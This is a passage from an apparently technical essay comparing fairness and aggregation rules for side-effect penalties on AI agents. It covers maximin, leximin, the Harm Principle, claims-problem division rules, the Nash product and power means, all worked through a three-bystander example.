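The sum of square roots treats losses to the better-off differently, giving them less weight but always counting them. Taking 10 points from Ana lowers the total by about 0.5, while taking 10 from Cal lowers it by about 1.3. A thousand losses like Ana's count a thousand times as much as one. The square root is concave, meaning that each further point adds less than the one before. The Nash product behaves like a sum of this kind, because maximizing a product of positive numbers is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms.

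More strongly concave functions can still favour F. If the designer instead minimizes the sum of the reciprocals, 1/w, doing nothing scores 0.0800 and F scores 0.0797, so the rule narrowly favours F. The same rule ranks B (0.0863) above A (0.0867). A designer therefore has to check for both faults, because a rule that avoids the worst choice among harmful actions may still give the agent a reason to harm someone when it could do nothing.

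### Who the model takes to be worst off

All these rules assume that the designer can tell who is worst off. In a reinforcement learning model, a low value may just mean that someone has a long way to walk. In Alamdari and colleagues' doll experiment, for instance, the worst-case rule favours the furthest agent, whose life is not necessarily worse than the others'.

Suppose a resident jogs to a park 40 steps away and a neighbour needs medicine from a cabinet 5 steps away. If each person loses one point per step, the jogger's value is −40 and the neighbour's is −5. Maximin treats the jogger as worst off, so the agent could add 35 steps to the neighbour's walk without changing the lowest value. Rewards that reflect how much the medicine matters might fix this case, but the designer would have to know to include them.

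A task that someone cannot complete causes a more serious failure. Suppose a student wants to bake, but the oven is broken and the agent cannot repair it. With a penalty of one point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the student's value is

−(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = −100

Nobody who loses at most one point per step can have a value below −100, so the lowest value is −100 whatever the agent does. The agent can therefore spoil all the other students' food without penalty. Under the worst-case return in the 2022 paper, this problem arises even if the student does not exist, as long as the designer gives this value function a positive probability. Alamdari's group warns in general terms that an inaccurate distribution over value functions may lead to harmful behaviour. The worst-case formula is especially vulnerable because a single wrong guess can set the minimum.

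Leximin handles the broken oven better, since it compares the next-lowest students when the lowest levels tie. But it depends on exact ties, and estimated levels rarely tie exactly. If Cal is at exactly 20 under both actions, leximin chooses A. If the agent overestimates his level under B by 0.01, leximin switches to B. That error decides whether Ana loses 40 points or Ben loses 12. Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani (2014), in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle*, mention this sensitivity to measurement error as a common objection to leximin. Maximin is continuous, so a small error in the levels changes the score only slightly.

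Leximin is also hard to use in a reward function, which has to be a single number. When welfare levels can take any value in a range, no single-number score reproduces leximin's ranking exactly. A designer can approximate the ranking with very steep Gini weights, or use leximin only to choose among a finite list of actions.

### What speaks for protecting the worst-off

The case for these rules starts with action C, which takes 5 points, a quarter of what Cal has and a twentieth of what Ana has. If a level near zero means going without food or medicine, Cal is the person who can least bear a loss, which is some reason to use a penalty that rules out harming him. Maximin also provides a floor. An agent that cares only about the lowest level and can always do nothing will never knowingly leave anyone below 20. Maximising the sum of levels doesn't guarantee this, because it would favour taking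 all of Cal's 20 points to give Ana 21.

A second argument concerns small losses to many people. Sakamoto gives the example of an expensive drug that greatly helps a few patients with an intractable disease, while everyone else pays a small share of the cost. Many people would accept this no matter how many people pay. Sakamoto generalises this into an axiom called strong non-aggregation. For any gain to one person, there is some smaller loss that is acceptable to impose on each of any number of others, provided the person who gains still ends up worse off than all of them.

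This seems a long way from action F, in which Ana's loss is fifteen times Cal's gain. Yet Sakamoto proves that leximin is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with anonymity, strong Pareto and replication invariance. Replication invariance means that if we replace each person with the same number of identical copies, the ranking stays the same. The example shows how these conditions lead to F:

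1. Suppose the axiom lets one person gain 2 points at a cost of 0.01 to each of any number of better-off people.
2. Make 3,000 copies of Ana, Ben and Cal.
3. Give 2 points to one Cal and take 0.01 from every Ana. By the axiom, the result is at least as good as before.
4. Do the same for each of the other Cals in turn. Every Cal ends at 22, and every Ana has lost 0.01 three thousand times, which is 30 points, so she ends at 70.
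5. By replication invariance, the same change is acceptable for the original three people. That change is action F.

Each step looks harmless because each Cal's gain is large compared with any one Ana's loss. But the Anas' losses add up over the steps, while the gains go to different Cals. Someone who accepts the drug example can still reject F by giving up replication invariance, as Fleurbaey and Tungodden did in 2010 when they proposed the geometric Gini rule.

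A designer might want large gains for some fixed number of people, say a hundred, to outweigh a small loss to one person in any larger population. Sakamoto also shows that this requirement conflicts with even a weak non-aggregation principle, which only prevents small losses to the richest from outweighing the interests of the very poorest. The two are compatible if the requirement instead refers to a fixed share of the population and replication invariance is dropped.

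### A harm principle that leads to leximin

Another argument appears to fit side-effect penalties even better because it starts from a principle about harm. Mariotti and Veneziani (2009), in *‘Non-interference’ implies equality*, derive leximin from a liberal idea that goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*: if a change affects only one person, society should not hold it against that person. Alcantud, in *Liberal approaches to ranking infinite utility streams*, formally restates their axiom, the Harm Principle. For a finite group of people, it runs as follows.

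Suppose society ranks x strictly above y. Let x′ and y′ be the same as x and y except that one person, i, is worse off in each:

x′ᵢ < xᵢ and y′ᵢ < yᵢ, while x′ⱼ = xⱼ and y′ⱼ = yⱼ for everyone else

If x′ᵢ > y′ᵢ, then society must rank x′ strictly above y′.

Under the Harm Principle, if a person suffers losses, possibly of different sizes, under both alternatives and still prefers the one society preferred before, society must not switch to preferring the other. Lombardi and Veneziani (2009) report in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle* that leximin is the only complete and consistent ranking that satisfies the Harm Principle, strong Pareto and anonymity. They call this surprising because the Harm Principle has no obvious egalitarian content.

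Alcantud presents a short argument by the economist François Maniquet that explains where the equality comes from. Applied to the three bystanders, it shows that nobody who accepts anonymity and the Harm Principle can rank doing nothing above action F. The levels below are in the order Ana, Ben, Cal.

1. Suppose doing nothing, (100, 50, 20), ranks strictly above F, (70, 50, 22).
2. By anonymity, doing nothing ties with (20, 50, 100), in which Ana and Cal have traded places. So (20, 50, 100) also ranks strictly above (70, 50, 22).
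3. Lower Cal's level in both, from 100 to 70 in the first and from 22 to 20 in the second. Cal is still better off in the first, and nobody else's level has changed. By the Harm Principle, (20, 50, 70) ranks strictly above (70, 50, 20).
4. These two lists contain the same levels with the names exchanged, so by anonymity they tie. This contradicts step 3.

F must therefore rank at least as high as doing nothing. By the same reasoning, so must a slightly worse action that leaves Ana at 69 and Cal at 21. F is better than that action for both of them, so the axiom named after harm and strong Pareto together rank F strictly above doing nothing, even though F takes 30 points from Ana.

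### Whether the axiom restrains an agent

The Harm Principle does not support a penalty on an agent's own actions, because it describes harm that the agent does not cause. In the axiom, one person suffers a loss under both alternatives, and society then chooses between them. Lombardi and colleagues say this loss may come from "negligence or bad luck". Ana's loss of 30, by contrast, occurs if the agent chooses F but not if the agent does nothing. The axiom also requires each loss to leave everyone else's welfare unchanged, whereas F makes Ana worse off and Cal better off.

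The axiom also doesn't mention a baseline. Step 2 of the argument for F uses anonymity to treat swapping Ana's and Cal's levels as no change, and a designer who penalizes clipped losses would reject that step. Lombardi and Veneziani emphasize how much anonymity contributes. Without it, the Harm Principle and strong Pareto allow a ranking based on Ana's welfare, with ties broken by Ben's and then by Cal's.

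The axiom also ignores how much people gain or lose, which a side-effect penalty has to measure. The sum of levels ranks B above C, by 158 to 155. Suppose an accident unrelated to the agent lowers Ana's level to 50 under B and 49 under C. The totals become 108 and 109, so the sum now ranks C above B. The Harm Principle forbids this reversal because Ana still prefers B. But her stake in the choice has shrunk from 5 points to 1, while Ben still stands to lose 7 more points under B than under C, and Cal 5 more under C than under B. It seems reasonable for Ana's smaller stake to count for less. Lombardi and colleagues accept that the principle may look objectionable because it disregards the size of welfare changes. They reply that it is meant to express protection from interference, and that comparing those changes between people is at best irrelevant to that purpose. That may be a fair defence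 of a liberal principle, but it doesn't much help a designer who must decide whether taking 40 points from Ana is worse than taking 12 from Ben.

Weakening the axiom still leads to a worst-off rule if other conditions are added. The Weak Harm Principle requires only that society not reverse its preference to the harmed person's disadvantage, so society may become indifferent. Combined only with anonymity, the principle allows rules that are not egalitarian in leximin's sense, such as counting how many people reach a decent standard of living. If strong Pareto is added and the ranking has to be complete, leximin is again the only possibility. If continuity is added as well and weak Pareto replaces strong Pareto, the result is maximin.

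The axiom has a counterpart for gains, under which society may not turn against someone who has become better off under both alternatives. Alcantud reports that this principle, combined with the same two conditions, leads to leximax, which compares the best-off people first. Leximax would choose B, since it leaves Ana at 100. This is awkward for anyone who uses the original axiom to defend the worst-off, because a liberal who thinks that society should leave people alone when only their own welfare changes has reason to accept both principles, and one favours the worst-off while the other favours the best-off. Mariotti and Veneziani (2013), in *On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements*, find that non-interference in its general form, combined with weak Pareto, makes the ranking dictatorial, so that one person's strict preferences always prevail.

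*No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (2021) applies a no-harm principle to an agent's own actions. A player may choose any action that does not eventually harm the other players relative to a reference point, and the action may benefit them. The paper contrasts this with the approach of Mariotti and Veneziani, which concerns society's preferences. If the reference point is the baseline, the principle rules out F because Ana ends 30 points lower, regardless of Cal's gain. It also rules out A, B and C, because each leaves somebody below the baseline. An agent that has to complete its task in one of those three ways still needs a measure of how bad each loss is.

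## Worst-case rules on losses: equal losses and who can bear them

Minimax loss scores each action by its largest individual loss, which is 40 for A, 12 for B and 5 for C. The agent therefore chooses C, which maximin on levels ranked last. Action F, which moves a ramp away from Ana's door to help Cal a little, scores 30 because Ana loses 30. Doing nothing scores 0, so an agent with no task has no reason to choose F, however much Cal would gain.

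Subtracting the baseline also corrects maximin's two mistakes about who is worst off. The student with the broken oven has a value of −100 whether or not the agent acts, so that student's loss is zero, and the agent can no longer spoil the other students' food without penalty. The jogger is 40 steps from the park either way, so if the agent adds 35 steps to the neighbour's walk to the medicine cabinet, the largest loss is the neighbour's 35.

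Clipping matters less for a worst-case rule than for a sum, because the largest loss and the largest clipped loss are equal unless everybody gains. When several actions would each benefit everybody, the unclipped rule favours the one whose smallest gain is largest, while the clipped rule scores them all 0.

Minimax loss still depends only on the largest individual loss. If Ana loses 40 points however the agent does the task, the agent can also take 40 from Ben and all 20 from Cal without changing the score. A leximin-style tie-break fixes this by comparing the largest losses first, then the second largest, and so on. But when the largest losses differ, the number of people who lose still has no effect on the ranking. Taking 5 points from each of a thousand people ranks above taking 6 from one person, although the totals are 5,000 and 6.

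### Losses as shares of the baseline

Under C, Ana and Cal each lose 5 points, and minimax loss treats the two losses as equally bad, even though Ana loses 5 percent of her baseline and Cal loses 25 percent of his. A designer who thinks this difference matters can divide each loss by the person's baseline to get the proportional loss, (b − w)/b.

| | Ana | Ben | Cal | Largest proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
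| Action A | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Action B | 0% | 24% | 0% | 24% |
| Action C | 5% | 10% | 25% | 25% |

B now ranks first, but only by one percentage point. If Cal's baseline were 21 instead of 20, C would take 23.8 percent from him and would rank first again. An agent that has to estimate baselines could easily make an error of that size.

Using proportional losses also removes the need for a common unit across people's scales, because multiplying all of one person's numbers by ten leaves their proportional losses unchanged. But each scale does need a meaningful zero. If we again subtract 90 from all of Ana's numbers, action A takes 400 percent of her baseline.

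This is a practical obstacle in reinforcement learning, because value functions built from step costs are usually negative. The student in the dirty kitchen falls from −3 to −7. Dividing the loss of 4 by −3 gives about −133 percent, which counts as an improvement under the formula. The designer would first have to decide what state counts as zero welfare for that student. Dividing by the baseline is also only one of many ways to weight losses more heavily for people who had less.

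### Dividing an estate that is too small

Economists have compared equal and proportional losses in a setting called the claims problem. Its standard example is a person who dies owing more than the estate is worth. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, defines it by a list of claims cᵢ and an estate E too small to pay them all. A rule gives each claimant an award xᵢ between zero and cᵢ, and the awards add up to E. If we read the claim as a baseline and the award as a welfare level, the loss is cᵢ − xᵢ.

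Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cal have claims of 100, 50 and 20 on an estate of 80. The claims add up to 170, so the three must lose 90 between them. The sum cannot help here, because every division has a total level of 80 and a total loss of 90. Three other rules can:

- Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount λ, or their full claim if that is smaller: xᵢ = min(cᵢ, λ). Here λ is 30.
- Constrained equal losses takes the same amount μ from everyone, or their full claim if that is smaller: xᵢ = max(cᵢ − μ, 0). An equal split of the 90 would take 30 from Cal, who has only 20. He therefore loses all 20, and Ana and Ben lose 35 each.
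- The proportional rule pays everyone the same fraction of their claim, here 80/170, or about 47 percent.

| | Ana's award | Ben's award | Cal's award | Ana's loss | Ben's loss | Cal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | 30 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Constrained equal losses | 65 | 15 | 0 | 35 | 35 | 20 |
| Proportional rule | 47.1 | 23.5 | 9.4 | 52.9 | 26.5 | 10.6 |

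These rules correspond to the worst-case rules for bystanders. Arin and Benito-Ostolaza note in *The Lexmax Rule for Bankruptcy Problems* that leximin selects constrained equal awards when it compares awards, and constrained equal losses when it compares losses with their signs reversed. In this example, minimax loss needs no tie-break. Cal can lose at most 20, so if nobody else loses more than 35, the losses can total 90 only as 35, 35 and 20. Maximin needs a tie-break because awards of 40, 20 and 20 have the same minimum as 30, 30 and 20. The proportional rule minimizes the largest proportional loss, because everyone loses about 53 percent and reducing one person's loss would raise someone else's above that level.

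Equalizing levels therefore takes 70 from Ana and nothing from Cal, while equalizing losses leaves Ana with 65 and Cal with nothing. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) says more generally that the equal-awards rule favours people with small claims and the equal-losses rule favours people with large ones. The proportional rule can also disadvantage small claimants when claims are very unequal.

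How badly Cal fares depends on the size of the shortfall. If the three had to lose only 15 between them, the total loss under C, constrained equal losses would leave them with C's levels of 95, 45 and 15, while constrained equal awards would take all 15 from Ana. Equal losses leaves Cal with nothing once the shortfall reaches 60. Equal awards takes nothing from him until the shortfall passes 110, by which point Ana and Ben are down to his level of 20.

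The outcome for Cal is easier to accept in a bankruptcy than among bystanders. A creditor who lent 20 and gets nothing back may have plenty of other money. But if 20 is all of Cal's welfare, nothing else can make up for losing it. So someone can endorse equal losses for creditors without endorsing them for welfare.

Bandyopadhyay's group proposes a compromise that first gives everyone an amount L, or their full claim if that is smaller, then divides the rest in proportion to what each person is still owed. With L = 10, Ana, Ben and Cal get about 42.1, 24.3 and 13.6. With L = 20, Cal gets his whole claim, and Ana and Ben get about 34.5 and 25.5. Raising L from 0 to 30 moves the division from the proportional rule to constrained equal awards.

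### Awards, losses and the conditions that separate the rules

Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, explain how equal awards and equal losses are related. Every rule f has a dual f*, which divides awards in the way f divides losses. If d is the list of claims and D their total, then

f*(E; d) = d − f(D − E; d)

In the example, the dual of constrained equal awards applies that rule to the missing 90 instead of the available 80. This assigns losses of 35 to Ana, 35 to Ben and 20 to Cal. Subtracting these losses from their claims leaves 65, 15 and 0, which is the division under constrained equal losses. The proportional rule is its own dual.

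Duality leaves open whether people should divide what they receive or what they lose. Aumann and Maschler cite the medieval jurist Maimonides, who used both approaches. He gave creditors equal awards from an insolvent estate, but when all the bidders at an auction withdrew, he made them share the seller's loss equally, with nobody paying more than they had bid. Aumann and Maschler observe that the direction of payment doesn't settle which approach to use, because creditors receive money from the court but are still worse off than before they made the loan. Bystanders are in a similar position if the agent leaves them with less than they would otherwise have had.

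The rule that Aumann and Maschler find in the Talmud, a body of ancient Jewish law, treats awards and losses alike. If the estate is less than half the total claims, it equalizes awards, but nobody gets more than half their claim. If the estate is more than half, it equalizes losses, but nobody loses more than half their claim. They explain the rule partly by psychology, since people who recover most of a debt think about what is missing, while people who recover little think about what they got. With an estate of 80, just under half of the 170 claimed, the awards are 45, 25 and 10. With a shortfall of 15, the rule takes 5 from each person, as constrained equal losses does. Unlike constrained equal losses, it never leaves Cal with nothing while there is anything to divide.

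The rules in the table also have a good deal in common. Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, reports a theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin that singles out these three as the only rules that meet the following conditions:

- Equal treatment of equals: people with equal claims get equal awards.
- Consistency: if any two claimants pool their awards and divide them again by the same rule, neither award changes.
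- Composition down: if the estate turns out to be smaller than announced, dividing it afresh gives the same result as treating the first awards as the new claims.
- Composition up: if the estate turns out to be larger, dividing it afresh gives the same result as keeping the first awards and dividing the extra among the unpaid parts of the claims.
- Homogeneity: multiplying the estate and all the claims by one factor multiplies every award by that factor.

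To choose among the three, we need a view about small claims. One condition, which Thomson calls conditional full compensation, protects them. If we cut every claim larger than Cal's to 20, the claims total 60. An estate of 80 can cover that, so the condition requires that Cal get his full 20. The dual condition, conditional null compensation, applies the same test to the shortfall of 90. Since 60 is also less than 90, it requires that Cal get nothing, so no rule can meet both conditions in this example.

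The 2002 paper *Sustainability in bankruptcy problems* proves that constrained equal awards is the only rule that satisfies conditional full compensation and composition down. By duality, constrained equal losses is the only rule that satisfies conditional null compensation and composition up. The first pair of properties seems easier to defend when the claims are people's welfare, since it is hard to see why Cal should lose everything because he started with little.

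Schlegel shows that dropping homogeneity joins the three rules into a continuous family, with a parameter θ that a designer could adjust. For θ other than zero, let

φ(x) = (e^(θx) − 1)/θ

Each award then solves φ(xᵢ) = λ · φ(cᵢ), where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes the awards add up to the estate. The rule approaches constrained equal awards as θ goes to −∞, equals the proportional rule at θ = 0, and approaches constrained equal losses as θ goes to +∞. With the estate of 80, Cal gets about 15 points at θ = −0.05 and about 4 at θ = 0.05. The right θ depends on the unit of welfare, so a designer who rescales everyone's numbers has to rescale θ too. Schlegel's paper is a preprint, and he says AI models generated the proof ideas and the results were then verified with human input.

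The rules also differ in whether claimants gain by merging or splitting. Under constrained equal losses, Ben and Cal gain by merging into one claimant with a claim of 70, because they lose 45 and keep 25 instead of 15. Under constrained equal awards, Ana gains by splitting into two claimants with claims of 50 each, which raises her total from 30 to 40. Schlegel finds that only the proportional rule removes both incentives.

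An AI designer faces a related choice when deciding whether a household is one bystander or several. Even under proportional loss, that choice can change which action the agent picks. If Ben and Cal form one household with a baseline of 70, B takes 12 points from it, or 17 percent, while C takes 10, or 14 percent, so merging Ben and Cal moves the agent's choice from B to C. The proportional rule is immune to merging when the same estate is divided again, but here the agent is choosing among actions that do different amounts of damage.

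### When the agent can avoid the loss

Some automated systems do have to divide a fixed loss. Schlegel came to the subject through futures exchanges, where a large price move can leave a trader unable to pay. The exchange then has to reduce the profitable positions on the other side of the market, and it needs a rule for dividing the reduction among their holders. This resembles dividing an estate, because the exchange cannot spare everyone.

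The bystanders lose 40 points in total under A, 12 under B and 15 under C, so the three options do not divide a fixed loss. This affects how much weight we can give to a fairness test from the claims problem. Aumann and Maschler call a division order-preserving if a person with a larger claim gets at least as large an award and bears at least as large a loss. B fails this test because Ben loses 12 while Ana, who has twice as much, loses nothing. Arin and Benito-Ostolaza show that a division that fails can always be made more equal by moving some of the award from one claimant to another. An agent limited to A, B and C cannot move 6 points of Ben's loss to Ana. It can switch to C, which passes the test but raises the total loss by 3 points. We cannot use the claims problem to judge whether passing the test is worth that extra loss, because the total in a claims problem is fixed.

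Often the agent can avoid the loss altogether. If the baseline is what happens when the agent does nothing, then doing nothing gives every bystander a clipped loss of zero. Clipped losses cannot be negative, so no action can score lower than doing nothing under any rule whose score never falls when somebody's clipped loss grows. Minimax loss, the clipped sum and the largest proportional loss (where baselines are positive) are all rules of this kind, so with no task to complete, they all allow the agent to leave everyone alone.

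When the agent has a task, the choice of rule can determine whether it acts at all. Suppose completing the task earns 10 points, doing nothing earns 0, and the agent subtracts its loss score from its reward. Under minimax loss, C is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent completes the task. Under the clipped sum, even B is worth 10 − 12 = −2, so the agent does nothing.

If the agent has another way to complete the task that harms nobody and also earns 10, it chooses that way under both rules. If the harmless way takes so many extra steps that it earns only 2, the agent still chooses C under minimax loss but chooses the harmless way under the clipped sum. Doubling the penalty weight reduces C's value under minimax loss to zero, and the agent then chooses the harmless way under both rules. With a heavy enough penalty, the choice of loss rule therefore matters only if the agent must complete its task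 and every way of doing so harms someone.

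## The Nash product: why it works on levels and fails on losses

The Nash product multiplies the bystanders' welfare levels, and the action with the largest product ranks first. If the agent does nothing, the product for Ana, Ben and Cal is 100 · 50 · 20 = 100,000. The table compares action F, which moves the ramp away from Ana's door to help Cal slightly, with the three ways to complete the task.

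| | Calculation | Product of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 60 · 50 · 20 | 60,000 |
| Action B | 100 · 38 · 20 | 76,000 |
| Action C | 95 · 45 · 15 | 64,125 |
| Action F | 70 · 50 · 22 | 77,000 |

Of the three ways to complete the task, B ranks first and A last, as under the sum. The product favours balance because each person's change counts as a fraction of what that person has. Taking 5 points from Cal cuts the product by a quarter, while taking 5 from Ana cuts it by a twentieth. Moving 10 points from Ana to Cal without loss would raise the product to 90 · 50 · 30 = 135,000. But F ranks below doing nothing, because Cal's gain of 2 points raises Cal's factor by only a tenth, which offsets a loss of about 9 points to Ana but not the 30 she loses. Maximin and leximin rank F above doing nothing.

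The product does not require a common unit, because only proportional changes matter. Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*, give an example with ten items and two people. One person values each item at 1, and the other values each at a billion. The sum of their totals is largest when the second person gets all ten items, and the lower of the two totals is largest when the first person gets nine. The product is largest when each person gets five.

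### Gains above a disagreement point

The product comes from bargaining theory. In 1950, John Nash analysed how two people might agree on a deal when both know the outcome if they fail to agree, called the disagreement point. His solution maximizes the product of their gains over that point. He considered only deals that leave neither person below it, so no factor in the product can be negative.

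*Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which two people divide a pleasant item and an unpleasant one. Having nothing to divide counts as zero. The pleasant item is worth 4 points to the first person and 1 to the second, and the unpleasant one is worth −2 and −5. Splitting both items in half leaves them at 1 and −2. The product of their gains is largest when the first person gets the whole unpleasant item and three quarters of the pleasant one, which leaves them at 1 and ¼, both better off than with nothing to divide.

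For a side-effect penalty, the natural disagreement point is the baseline, so the gains would be w − b. But each of A, B and C makes somebody worse off and nobody better off, so none meets Nash's condition. The product of levels works in the example because it sets the disagreement point at zero welfare instead, and everyone stays above zero.

### What happens when the factors are losses

Since smaller losses are better, the obvious adaptation is to minimize the product of the losses. A scores 40 · 0 · 0 = 0, B scores 0 · 12 · 0 = 0, and C scores 5 · 5 · 5 = 125. The agent then has no reason to prefer B to A, and it rejects C, the only action that spreads the loss evenly. One unharmed bystander makes the product zero, so the agent could take everything Ana and Ben have without penalty, as long as Cal lost nothing.

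Adding 1 to each loss removes the zeros but leaves a second fault. A now scores 41, B 13 and C 216, so B ranks above A but C is still last. The first point that Ben loses doubles the product, while raising Ana's loss from 40 to 41 increases it by only about 2 percent. Further harm therefore adds least to the product when it falls on the person who has already lost the most.

Maximizing the product of losses would put C first, but for the wrong reason. If the agent took 10 points from each person instead of 5, the score would rise from 125 to 1,000, and taking everything they had would raise it to 100,000.

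Signed changes, with losses negative and gains positive, do not help either, because the product of two losses is positive. Suppose an action takes 40 points from Ana and 12 from Ben and gives Cal 2. Its score is (−40) · (−12) · 2 = 960. An action that gives each of them 5 points scores only 125. *Greedy Algorithms for Fair Division of Mixed Manna* (Aleksandrov and Walsh, 2019) gives an example with two people and three items. Each person values one item at 2 and the other person's favourite at −4, and both value the third item at 1. The product is largest, at 12, when each person has the item they dislike, which leaves them at −3 and −4. Swapping those two items would raise their values to 3 and 2 but lower the product to 6.

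### Dividing chores

Researchers in fair division have met the same difficulties with chores, meaning items people would rather not have. For indivisible goods, maximizing the Nash product gives a division that is efficient, so nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The division is also envy-free up to one item, which means that any envy disappears once one item is removed from the envied person's bundle. For chores, envy-freeness up to one item means that any envy disappears once the envious person drops one of their own chores.

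Suppose two people must divide four identical chores, and each chore is a loss of one point for whoever does it. Aleksandrov and Walsh point out that the product of losses is smallest when one person does all four, because 4 · 0 = 0. If each person has to do at least one, the smallest product is 3 · 1 = 3, compared with 2 · 2 = 4 for an even split. The person with three chores would still envy the other after dropping one.

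Maximizing the product gives the even split here, but it works only because the total cost is fixed. In another of their examples, the costs differ:

| | Chore 1 | Chore 2 | Chore 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to person 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Cost to person 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The largest product is 12. One way to reach it is to give person 1 the first and third chores, at a cost of 6, and person 2 the second, at a cost of 2. Both would be better off swapping the first two chores, which would lower their costs to 5 and 1. Aleksandrov and Walsh present the example as one in which every division with the largest product is inefficient, but giving one person the third chore and the other the first two also yields 4 · 3 = 12, and this division is efficient. Their conclusion does hold if the third chore costs 3 instead of 4, because the inefficient divisions then yield 5 · 2 = 10 and the efficient ones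 described above yield 3 · 3 = 9.

Eckart and colleagues prove that the difficulty with chores extends beyond the product. They consider every rule that scores a division by people's costs, gives a higher score when everyone's costs are higher, and selects a division with the lowest score. No such rule always avoids envy, even approximately. For exact envy-freeness, four chores that people can share in fractions are enough to show why:

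1. Each chore costs person 1 one point. The first costs person 2 one point, and the other three cost person 2 four points each.
2. Person 1 envies person 2 unless person 2 does at least two chores' worth of work, which costs person 2 at least 5. To keep person 2 from envying person 1, person 1 must do more than 1.5 chores' worth, at a cost of more than 1.5.
3. Giving person 2 only the first chore leads to costs of 3 and 1. If the rule selects an envy-free division, that division scores no higher than (3, 1). But its costs are above 1 and 3, so it scores higher than (1, 3). Therefore (3, 1) scores higher than (1, 3).
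4. If the two people exchange cost lists, the same argument shows that (1, 3) scores higher than (3, 1), which is a contradiction.

The theorem also covers the sum of costs and the largest cost, so it is no reason to prefer either of them to the product. The theorem probably matters less for bystanders, because envy concerns how required tasks are divided among people, and an agent choosing between A, B and C is not assigning tasks.

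*Public* chores are a closer match, since one decision affects everybody. *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores* (2025) studies a group that chooses one project at each step, where people bear a cost for projects they disapprove of. It considers minimizing the total cost, which corresponds to the sum of losses, and minimizing the maximum cost, which corresponds to minimax loss. Choosing the project with the fewest disapprovals at each step minimizes the total, but the paper notes that the outcome may be unfair.

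### Critical points on the efficient frontier

The product of costs has a role in dividing chores, but competitive divisions need not maximize or minimize it. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) studies these divisions, in which each chore pays a certain rate, everyone must earn the same amount, and each person earns it in the way that costs them least. The rates are set so that all the chores get done. The resulting division is efficient and free of envy.

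The efficient frontier is the set of cost combinations at which nobody's cost can fall unless someone else's rises. Each point on the frontier lies on a curve along which the product of costs stays constant. The point is critical if every feasible combination of costs lies on the same side of the curve's tangent at that point. Peaks and dips of the product along the frontier are both critical when everyone has some cost. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that the competitive divisions of chores are exactly those at critical points where everyone has some cost.

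In their example, two people share three divisible chores, which cost the first person 1, 3 and 1 and the second person 2, 1 and 1. There are four competitive divisions:

| First person's cost | Second person's cost | Product | Position along the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | The product levels off, then keeps rising |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | Highest peak |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Dip |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 2.08 | Lower peak |

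At either end of the frontier, one person does everything and the product of their costs is zero. Minimizing the product therefore selects one of the ends, neither of which is competitive. Maximizing it without staying on the frontier selects a wasteful division in which the first person does only the second chore and the second person does the other two. Each then has a cost of 3, and the product is 9, although both could have had a cost of 1.5.

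Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the competitive division with the largest product, but acknowledge that they offer no specific ethical argument for it. In the example, this rule chooses the even division, but it can also choose an uneven one. *Dividing Bads is Harder than Dividing Goods* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2020) gives a case with two people and two chores. Each person has an easy chore with a burden of 1 and a hard chore with a much larger burden, say 9, and each one's easy chore is the other's hard one. If both do their easy chore, each has a burden of 1. In the other two competitive divisions, one person has a burden of 5 and the other about 0.56. The product is 1 for the even division and about 2.8 for each of the others, so choosing the largest product gives one person five times the burden they would have under the even division. Chaudhury and colleagues regard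 the even division as clearly the best of the three.

The number of competitive divisions can grow exponentially with the number of people and chores. Bogomolnaia and colleagues give an example with six people, five chores and 31 competitive divisions. *Competitive Allocation of a Mixed Manna* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2020) shows that the number is odd except in degenerate cases. The example with four divisions is degenerate because the product's slope is zero at a corner of the frontier.

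Having many solutions is a practical problem when losses are estimated. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that when at least four people divide at least two chores, no rule that always selects a single outcome can be efficient, envy-free and continuous. If a single-outcome rule is efficient and envy-free, a small error in one person's estimated losses can therefore make the outcome change abruptly.

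More recent work has moved further from the product. *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (Mahara, 2025) proves that an efficient division of indivisible chores that is envy-free up to one chore always exists, at least when each person's costs add up across chores. For goods, maximizing the Nash product gives such a division, but Mahara notes that no similar technique is known for chores. The proof instead minimizes a weighted sum of costs and uses a fixed-point argument to find suitable weights. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (Tao and Zheng, 2025) keeps the link with competitive divisions but reformulates the optimization to avoid "poles", which are points where someone's cost is zero and the logarithm of the product falls to minus infinity.

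### Exponents that suit losses

The power mean shows why the product suits levels but not losses. It raises each person's number to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks positive numbers as the product does, and as p grows without limit it approaches the largest number. When p is below 1, each further point added to one person's number raises the mean by less. Maximizing the mean of levels therefore favours balance, while minimizing the mean of losses favours concentrating them on fewer people. Eckart and colleagues show that if two people find each chore equally burdensome, minimizing the mean with any exponent below 1 gives all the work to one of them.

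For the three bystanders, the sums of powers of the losses are:

| | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 6.3 | 40 | 1,600 | 40 |
| Action B | 3.5 | 12 | 144 | 12 |
| Action C | 6.7 | 15 | 75 | 5 |

C goes from last to first as the exponent p rises, and it overtakes B at about p = 1.25. A designer who wants a rule between the sum of losses and minimax loss can therefore sum the squared losses, which avoids all the failures of the product as long as gains count as zero.

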